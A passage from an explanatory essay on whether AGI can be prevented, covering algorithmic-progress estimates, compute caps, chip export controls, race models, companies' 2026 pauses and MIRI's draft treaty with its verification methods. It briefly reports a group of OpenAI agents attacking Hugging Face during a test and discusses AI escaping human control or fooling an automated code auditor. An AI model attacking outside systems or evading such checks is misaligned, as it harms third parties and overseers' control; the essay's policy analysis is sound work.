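The figure for large models, however, is extrapolated from much smaller ones. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the final runs took three days on eight older chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it heroic to infer from such runs what happens with 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that making the gap between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller could put the total anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, although the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. They may also have underrated LSTMs, because nobody has spent years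 learning how to train very large ones.

The study also included no experiments on data, which may matter more than architecture. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in their training text. On what they call a naive interpretation, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data. Developers can copy a good dataset almost as easily as an algorithm, so this kind of progress could help small groups more than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Epoch AI thinks data and scale were both important, but is not sure they account for the whole gain.

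### Cheap ideas

A method that is useful only in a large data centre may still have been invented on a small computer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used to train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated from each method's original paper how many operations the experiments had used and how fast the hardware was. A quarter of the methods needed almost no training compute, because they were quicker ways of doing the same calculation and researchers only had to check that they worked.

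Barnett then asked which of the methods a compute cap would have prevented. A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His method could understate or overstate how well a cap would work. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and large companies often use far more compute than an idea's inventors did to check that it works at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Counting that work would make a cap look more effective. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, stop unpromising experiments sooner and look for ideas that suit small machines.

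Among methods that used significant compute, the number of operations used in experiments also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical new method in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP to develop, and the typical hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap on compute might therefore obstruct future research more than it would have obstructed past research, unless researchers are using more compute only because they have more.

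The transformer fits both Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was about 1 per cent of what Barnett's cap of eight H100s would allow. All their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Most of the transformer's benefit, however, went to developers who later trained models with hundreds or thousands of times as much compute. Small developers also benefit from some inventions. Sanderson and colleagues measured a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold from those that helped at both of the sizes they tested.

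So a compute cap would probably let researchers keep finding better methods while preventing them from getting the full benefit. The unused ideas would accumulate, and a group that later escaped the cap could apply all of them at once. If publishing algorithms were banned but compute were not limited, developers could keep improving their models by running known algorithms on bigger computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* presents the record of scale-dependent methods as moderate evidence that such a ban would be ineffective.

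### How fast the requirement falls

Published estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

The 2024 study found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. It covered the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and left out later stages such as reinforcement learning.

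Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure abilities more broadly. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so Ho and colleagues combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They then assumed that a model's ability A depends on its training compute F according to

A = k log F + b,

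where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, because the models in each family differed in size but used the same method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The answer depends heavily on k. Using one Llama family alone gives a 4-fold improvement a year, using another gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. The equation also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

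The highest estimate is for catching up with earlier models using less compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, measured how quickly the compute used to reach each of several scores fell after a model first reached it. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Removing two models that critics thought unrepresentative reduced the average to 44-fold and left the median unchanged. Neither summary is very reliable, because the estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold a year to about 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

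| Source | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | About 3-fold | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1-fold | Gain over an LSTM as training runs grew, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6-fold (1 to 50) | Scores on many tests, most capable models |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | Matching a score that another model has already reached, 2023–2025 |
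| Epoch AI | About 10-fold (2 to 50) | Best guess for all stages of training |

Followers can catch up faster than the frontier advances because they can distil a stronger model. Compute estimates usually count the training of the small model but not of the large one that produced its training data. DistilBERT, an early example described by Epoch AI, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's BERT for 3 per cent of the training compute, but it required BERT to be trained first. A focus on well-known tests may also make later models look more efficient than they are.

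Scher's figures are therefore useful for estimating how soon many groups could afford an AGI that already existed, but they are a poor guide to how soon anyone could build the first AGI with little compute, when there would be nothing to distil. The lower rates are more relevant to that question, and even they may be too high. Byrnes points out that if developers switched to transformers once and then only built bigger ones, the usual method would still show progress every year, because the advantage over LSTMs would keep growing. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to perhaps 10-fold in total, or about 30 per cent a year. He says he wrote the piece quickly and has no experience of training language models.

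### How little compute could AGI need?

Better algorithms cannot keep reducing the compute needed at any measured rate forever, since any method needs some compute. The human brain gives a rough idea of how low the requirement could go.

In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated the brain's computing power in several ways, one of which was to count the signals passing between nerve cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between these cells, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to do what the brain does, and that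 there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21.

A single H100, which anyone with tens of thousands of dollars can buy, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usually used for AI. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, that is fast enough to run a mind like a person's, though the chip may not have enough memory. But his figure applies only if someone has the right software, which may be very hard to create.

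Training needs a separate estimate. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 operations a second their brain has performed about 10^24 operations. That is only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Eight H100s running at full speed could perform that many in about four years. On this estimate, a cap on large training runs might not stop somebody who had an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

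However, the brain's design came from evolution. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations, or 10^17 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime. Engineers would not have to repeat the whole search because, unlike evolution, they can reason about what they build. But they might have to repeat some of it, and nobody knows how much.

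Byrnes expects the lower figure to be closer to the truth. He thinks that a new kind of AI will eventually replace language models, and that it will need very little compute to get from random weights to AGI if engineers implement it well. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom", he calls this a "brain in a box in a basement". He reasons that much of human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the brain, which people have not yet worked out. People learn science and invent technology after reading far less text than a language model does, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible.

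One objection is that evolution may have given the brain a great deal of built-in knowledge, which a new algorithm would have to acquire in some other way. But the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes of information, much of it unrelated to the brain, so it cannot store detailed knowledge of the world. It could still contain many useful biases about what to pay attention to and how to learn, and those might be very hard to rediscover.

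The brain's efficiency also may not carry over to chips. Carlsmith's estimate covers the number of operations, but an AI chip can work at full speed only if data reaches it quickly enough, while the brain has its memory and processing in the same place. Perhaps the best evidence against Byrnes is that researchers have tried for decades to build brain-like learning systems, and none has come close to the transformer at general tasks. This evidence is weakened by the fact that transformers themselves would have looked unremarkable on the computers of the 1990s, but it still makes it unlikely that such an algorithm is easy to find.

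AI systems might find a way to build AGI with much less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if AI took over AI research and each improvement made it better at finding the next. If that process sped up without new chips, Forethought says, hardware constraints would not affect how quickly AI became extremely powerful. Epoch AI thinks this is less likely than it once seemed, because past gains relied so much on larger training runs, but does not rule it out. A ban that worked would prevent much of this by stopping developers from building systems that could do AI research alone. But it might come too late if existing systems could already help a small team find a method that needs much less compute.

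Premise 4 is therefore probably false of current AI, but it may be true of some method that nobody has found. Independent discovery of such a method would be far more dangerous, because there would be no large data centre to restrict.

### Chips as a point of control

Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. NVIDIA designs most of the chips used to train AI, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC depends on machines that print fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all of the fast memory that the chips need. A country that wanted its own supply would have to replace several of these companies as well as learn how to design a chip.

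Large groups of chips are also hard to hide. One H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, which is as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. A site of that size needs a large power connection and gives off heat that satellites may be able to detect.

Chips, like fissile material, are scarce and difficult to make, but they are harder to track. Manufacturers sell millions of them each year to ordinary businesses, and chips do not emit radiation that an inspector could detect. A server with eight H100s fits in a cupboard and uses about as much power as a few electric ovens. Hardware controls are therefore much better suited to stopping a training run on 100,000 chips than one on eight. But chips fail or become outdated within years, while uranium and plutonium remain usable in weapons for a very long time. A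 group cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind, although its old ones would still be enough for many experiments.

### How the export controls have worked

In October 2022, the United States banned selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which was nearly as fast as the H100 at AI calculations but exchanged data more slowly, so the company could still sell it in China. In October 2023, the government extended the rule to cover such chips.

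DeepSeek used H800s to train V3, the model on which it later built R1. According to Sanderson and colleagues, training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while a Llama model that performed no better took 30.8 million on the unrestricted H100. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is roughly right, the company partly made up for worse hardware with better methods, including some of the 36 that Barnett counts.

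The controls still had an effect. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The equipment controls have also held back Chinese chip manufacturing. ASML has never been allowed to ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and Chinese factories have struggled to make advanced chips in numbers comparable to factories that have the machines. Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the American leaders, with help from published methods and distillation.

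Chips have also reached China illegally. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips. Cases like this show that smuggling is profitable, but they include only the smugglers who were caught. Chinese companies could also rent chips located in other countries, which the American rule of November 2026 was partly meant to prevent.

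The US government has been inconsistent about which chips NVIDIA may sell to China. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, then allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said NVIDIA could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The controls would probably have been tighter if the government had not also wanted the sales. A government enforcing a ban on AGI would also be tempted to loosen it for commercial gain.

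Barnett thinks export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for the necessary experiments. The controls may still limit how many large models a rival can train and how many customers it can serve. But they were meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and they don't limit the compute that American companies can use at home.

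## Can one company or country prevent AGI by holding back?

Export controls restrict other people's chips, but a company or country that feared AGI could also decide not to build it with the chips it already has. The usual objection is that somebody else would build it anyway. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this objection in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

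### What one withdrawal achieves

Suppose the leading company would build AGI in January 2030 and its closest rival would build it in June. If the leader stops and nothing else changes, AGI arrives five months later. If a company further back stops, the date doesn't change. A company that stops can therefore delay the first AGI by at most roughly the gap between the leader and its closest rival.

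According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, he wrote that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. On those figures, one American company could delay AGI by a few months, and the whole United States could delay it by up to a year.

The delay would be longer if the runner-up had been copying the leader, because it would have nobody to copy. It would be shorter if the leader's researchers, customers and the chips it would have bought went to the runner-up. It could be much longer if other companies followed the leader's example by holding back too.

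One company acting alone probably can't prevent AGI, but it may be able to delay it, and even a few months could be valuable to people working on safety. Ten companies could change a great deal by leaving the field together, even if any one of them would change very little by leaving on its own.

### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several groups that could each take some action affecting everyone. Each group wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but its estimate of the action's value contains a random error. A group may therefore take a harmful action because it has overestimated its value.

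If each of N groups has an independent probability p of making this mistake, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 65 per cent. With twenty groups it is 88 per cent. The most optimistic group effectively decides for everybody, even though the average group may have judged the action correctly.

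Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that the groups could share their evidence. A group could also consider why nobody else has acted, and require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), notes that the groups could let one member decide for all of them. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, though the paper favours laws and other established institutions. Members could still disagree with the decision as long as they obeyed it.

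The same problem can work against a ban. If a project needs everyone's cooperation, one member who misjudges it can block it, just as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. A treaty that took effect only when every country had joined would let any one country block the ban.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without the consent of others have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. This is a reasonable objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker for AGI if a mistake would be irreversible, because nobody could learn from it and try again.

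The 65 per cent figure also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI companies. Their errors are not independent, because they read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 10 per cent. But companies want profits as well as the common good, so each may be more likely to go ahead than a purely altruistic group.

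An agreement could change p, each group's chance of going ahead. Companies and governments could share evidence of danger, which they do not do in the basic model, and penalties could make going ahead less attractive. If these measures reduced each group's chance from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten went ahead would fall to just under 10 per cent. If the ten groups instead merged into three, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 27 per cent.

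### A race to build it first

Competing companies may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

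A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers another team's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all of them choose the same safety level. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous in that case, which costs it ε/n. When the gain and the cost are equal, no team has a reason to change its safety level, which is then

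s = μ/(en),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

In this model, the race becomes slightly safer when one team leaves. If enmity is 1, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent. But all the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk. If the most careful company left a real race, the remaining companies might be more reckless on average, which is a common argument for a careful company to stay.

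Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team then cuts precautions to catch up. It rises to 42 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival also cuts precautions. Publishing who is ahead could therefore make a race more dangerous unless an agreement also stopped the teams from competing on speed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge, or agree to take more precautions than they would choose separately.

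In this model, some team always builds the AI, so we can use it to study how safe the first AI will be, but not whether a group could prevent it. To study prevention, we would have to add the option of not building.

Suppose a country values an AGI it controls at 100, one its rival controls at 50, a world without AGI at 80 and a loss of control at 0. If both countries build, each is equally likely to finish first, but rushing makes a loss of control more likely. The table gives a country's expected value from each choice.

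| Chance of losing control | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% alone, 50% in a race | Hold back | 80 | 35 |
| | Build | 70 | 37.5 |
| 10% alone, 20% in a race | Hold back | 80 | 45 |
| | Build | 90 | 60 |

When the danger is high, each country does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and by building if it expects the other to build. Trustworthy information about the rival's plans could be enough to prevent the race. When the danger is lower, each does better by building no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither built. Preventing the race would then require penalties as well as trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest might lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, while other writers who also assume self-interest expect a race. They may disagree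 mainly about how dangerous the technology is.

### How companies behaved in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on which safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new rule makes the "someone else will" argument part of company policy. If every company adopted it, none would pause in a close race, even if they all thought continuing was too dangerous.

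OpenAI held back several times that year, after its systems misbehaved. In July, a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

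Rivals did not wait for OpenAI. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as the "someone else will" argument predicts. But OpenAI paused to fix particular problems, not to prevent AGI, and it had not asked its rivals to stop too. Its pauses suggest that a company can accept a short delay in a competitive market, but they are weaker evidence that others will hold back too.

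By then Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), whose title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of AI companies. An employee who objects to AGI faces much the same problem as a company, because the employer can replace anyone who resigns. A joint letter helps by showing each signatory how many colleagues agree.

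Amodei argued for slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which sped up progress, and because he feared that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

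Anthropic could do only the first of these alone, and it committed to that immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei said that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law is probably part of the difficulty, since it generally restricts agreements between companies to limit output.

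President Trump rejected a slowdown, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and saying that the United States would keep its lead over China. In late September the White House agreed to a voluntary accord with leading companies that, according to Amodei, encourages steps similar to admitting evaluators. But the accord does not limit how fast companies may advance. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that a law may be more likely under the new Democratic-majority Congress, though Trump could veto it.

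On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's behaviour. Anthropic also began a trial of a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay by Amodei's company is a real concession in a race where the leaders are a few months apart, but it is much shorter than he thinks is useful. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026) also reports that the company's small-scale research continued. New methods often come from small experiments, so postponing one large training run may do little to slow their discovery.

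The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that any company's share price will fall immediately if it slows down.

Critics doubt that a company can restrain a race while trying to lead it. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company with good safety practices pressures others to adopt them. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to build superintelligence pushes others to race too. If he is right, a leader that withdrew might delay AGI by longer than its lead over rivals, because they would have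 less reason to hurry.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies set the pace of AI development. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what is profitable. He also notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when it proposed to slow it down. A leader may sincerely fear the technology and still prefer rules that preserve its lead, so rivals have some reason to distrust its proposal.

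### Is China racing?

If American companies agreed to stop, the most important remaining competitors would be Chinese. Whether China is racing depends on what racing means. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define it as acting primarily to achieve AGI faster than others. Under this definition, a country could spend heavily on AI to improve its factories and hospitals without racing.

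American officials often speak as if there is a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that President Biden's senior officials privately described every move as calculated to keep China from winning. Yet the Trump administration has let NVIDIA sell powerful chips to China, which a government determined to win such a race would be unlikely to do.

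The evidence about China is weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, calls the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence a fiction, created almost entirely by people and organisations associated with the United States. He argues that the real race is mainly between American companies, and that politicians' fear of China helps some of them win investment and avoid regulation.

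Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) largely agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with seeking a lasting military advantage. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, emphasises using AI throughout the economy rather than building AGI.

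Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has described AGI as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the eventual aim. Companies say such things partly to attract staff and investors, but American companies do too, and people generally take their statements seriously. A government could also pursue AGI in secret, so a lack of public statements is only moderate evidence that it isn't doing so.

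The Chinese government's intentions matter less to the "someone else will" argument than to whether China would agree to a joint halt. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones might continue for ordinary commercial reasons, even without an official policy of racing. But a government that was not already trying to win would have less to give up by agreeing to a halt.

China's response to Amodei's September proposal was hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some basis for this, because Amodei insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and supported continued restrictions on China's access to chips, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps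 to pace AI development*. Chinese leaders could reject a proposal that would keep China permanently behind and still be willing to accept equal limits.

The two governments have at least begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, they agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to continue discussions. A hotline could help them exchange evidence of danger, which seems useful given the unilateralist's curse and the example of the two countries. But neither has promised to slow down.

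### Can belief create the race?

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised, as Szilard had, that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and resolved to tell nobody. When war began he told colleagues after all, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors credit that decision with starting Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, so an exaggerated belief about a rival had helped to produce the bomb.

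Rendall and colleagues fear that something similar could happen with AGI. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if American leaders keep saying they intend to win. Each country could then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to hurry.

The case for racing also depends on what the winner would get. Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments tacitly assume that whoever builds AGI will control it. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but if AI escapes human control, the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all cross by walking carefully, but one might run because he expects someone else to, and break the ice under everyone.

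Grace's comparison applies best when the danger is high and the developers know it, as in the upper half of the table of choices for two countries. Convincing each side that the other will hold back could then change what both do. The comparison applies less well to a developer who thinks the danger is low. Such a developer would keep building AGI even if nobody else did, because it would expect enormous profits with or without a rival.

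## What would a ban have to do, and how long could it hold?

To prevent AGI, a ban would have to stop even developers who want to break it, so inspectors would need something they can check. The most detailed attempt to write such a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with reasons and historical precedents. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

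MIRI's draft targets superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce such a system, so the draft tries to halt progress earlier, which in practice would also ban any AGI that could automate AI research.

### Caps on training and chips

The draft limits the total compute that anyone may use to train a model.

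| Compute for one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may train without permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, except for specific purposes such as medical technology |

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the upper limit would rule out new models trained with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because each operation achieves more as methods improve. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Many of these have public weights that no treaty could recall, so the draft only caps their further training, at 10^23 FLOP.

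These limits would achieve little if people could train large models on hidden chips. Owners would therefore have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. On optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

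Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect it to be quite difficult below 100. The draft's limit is well below the size they are confident agencies could detect.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and from the outside, a chip running a model for customers looks the same as one training a new model. But with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A data centre wired with slow cables could therefore serve customers without being able to train large models. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the declared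 work to check the results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each had a veto. The council could order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. But the council would have to agree unanimously, so as the draft is worded, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments continue to spy on each other and by offering asylum to people who report violations. A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

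### Why ban research as well?

Limits on chips would weaken as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large as the year before. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

Steady progress would at least give officials time to lower the caps, but a sudden advance might not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A method unrelated to today's neural networks might need little compute from the start.

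Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a similar case in *Why a research ban?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about better algorithms "in the privacy of their own minds", and that some might share results through an underground network. But they think that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest.

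They offer no evidence for this percentage, and the number of people deterred may be the wrong measure. A government that secretly employed 200 excellent researchers would barely change that number but could do a large share of the remaining work. Their concession about private thought does less damage to their argument, because researchers usually have to test an idea before they know whether it works. However, many tests are small. Barnett found that about half of the methods he studied needed no more than eight H100s, which suggests that a cap on chips could not enforce a ban on research by itself.

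Article VIII of the draft agreement restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI and on ways of spreading training across many small sites to avoid the caps. It also covers research on more efficient chips and better ways of making them, since those would be easier to hide. A technical body would decide which research to forbid and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could legally fund, teach or publish the forbidden kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

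### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that people are obeying a research ban or to make the ban harder to break. Some already exist, and others would need years of development.

| Target | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, espionage, search warrants, sting operations |
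| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, screening what people ask AI systems to do |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Keeping algorithms and capable models secure |

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects. An American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects through their tips, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent. Its members can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member country, but none has ever done so.

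For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all its code and had not found a way to fool the AI system.

Perhaps the most useful proposal is to examine every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a much larger cluster to get the full benefit. If inspectors watched all the large clusters and recognised the new method, the laboratory could use it only on small machines, although inspection would not prevent the discovery itself.

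The number of people to watch is large but perhaps manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to building the best models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors could interview the most important researchers and keep track of where they worked. A treaty could also help pay for these researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

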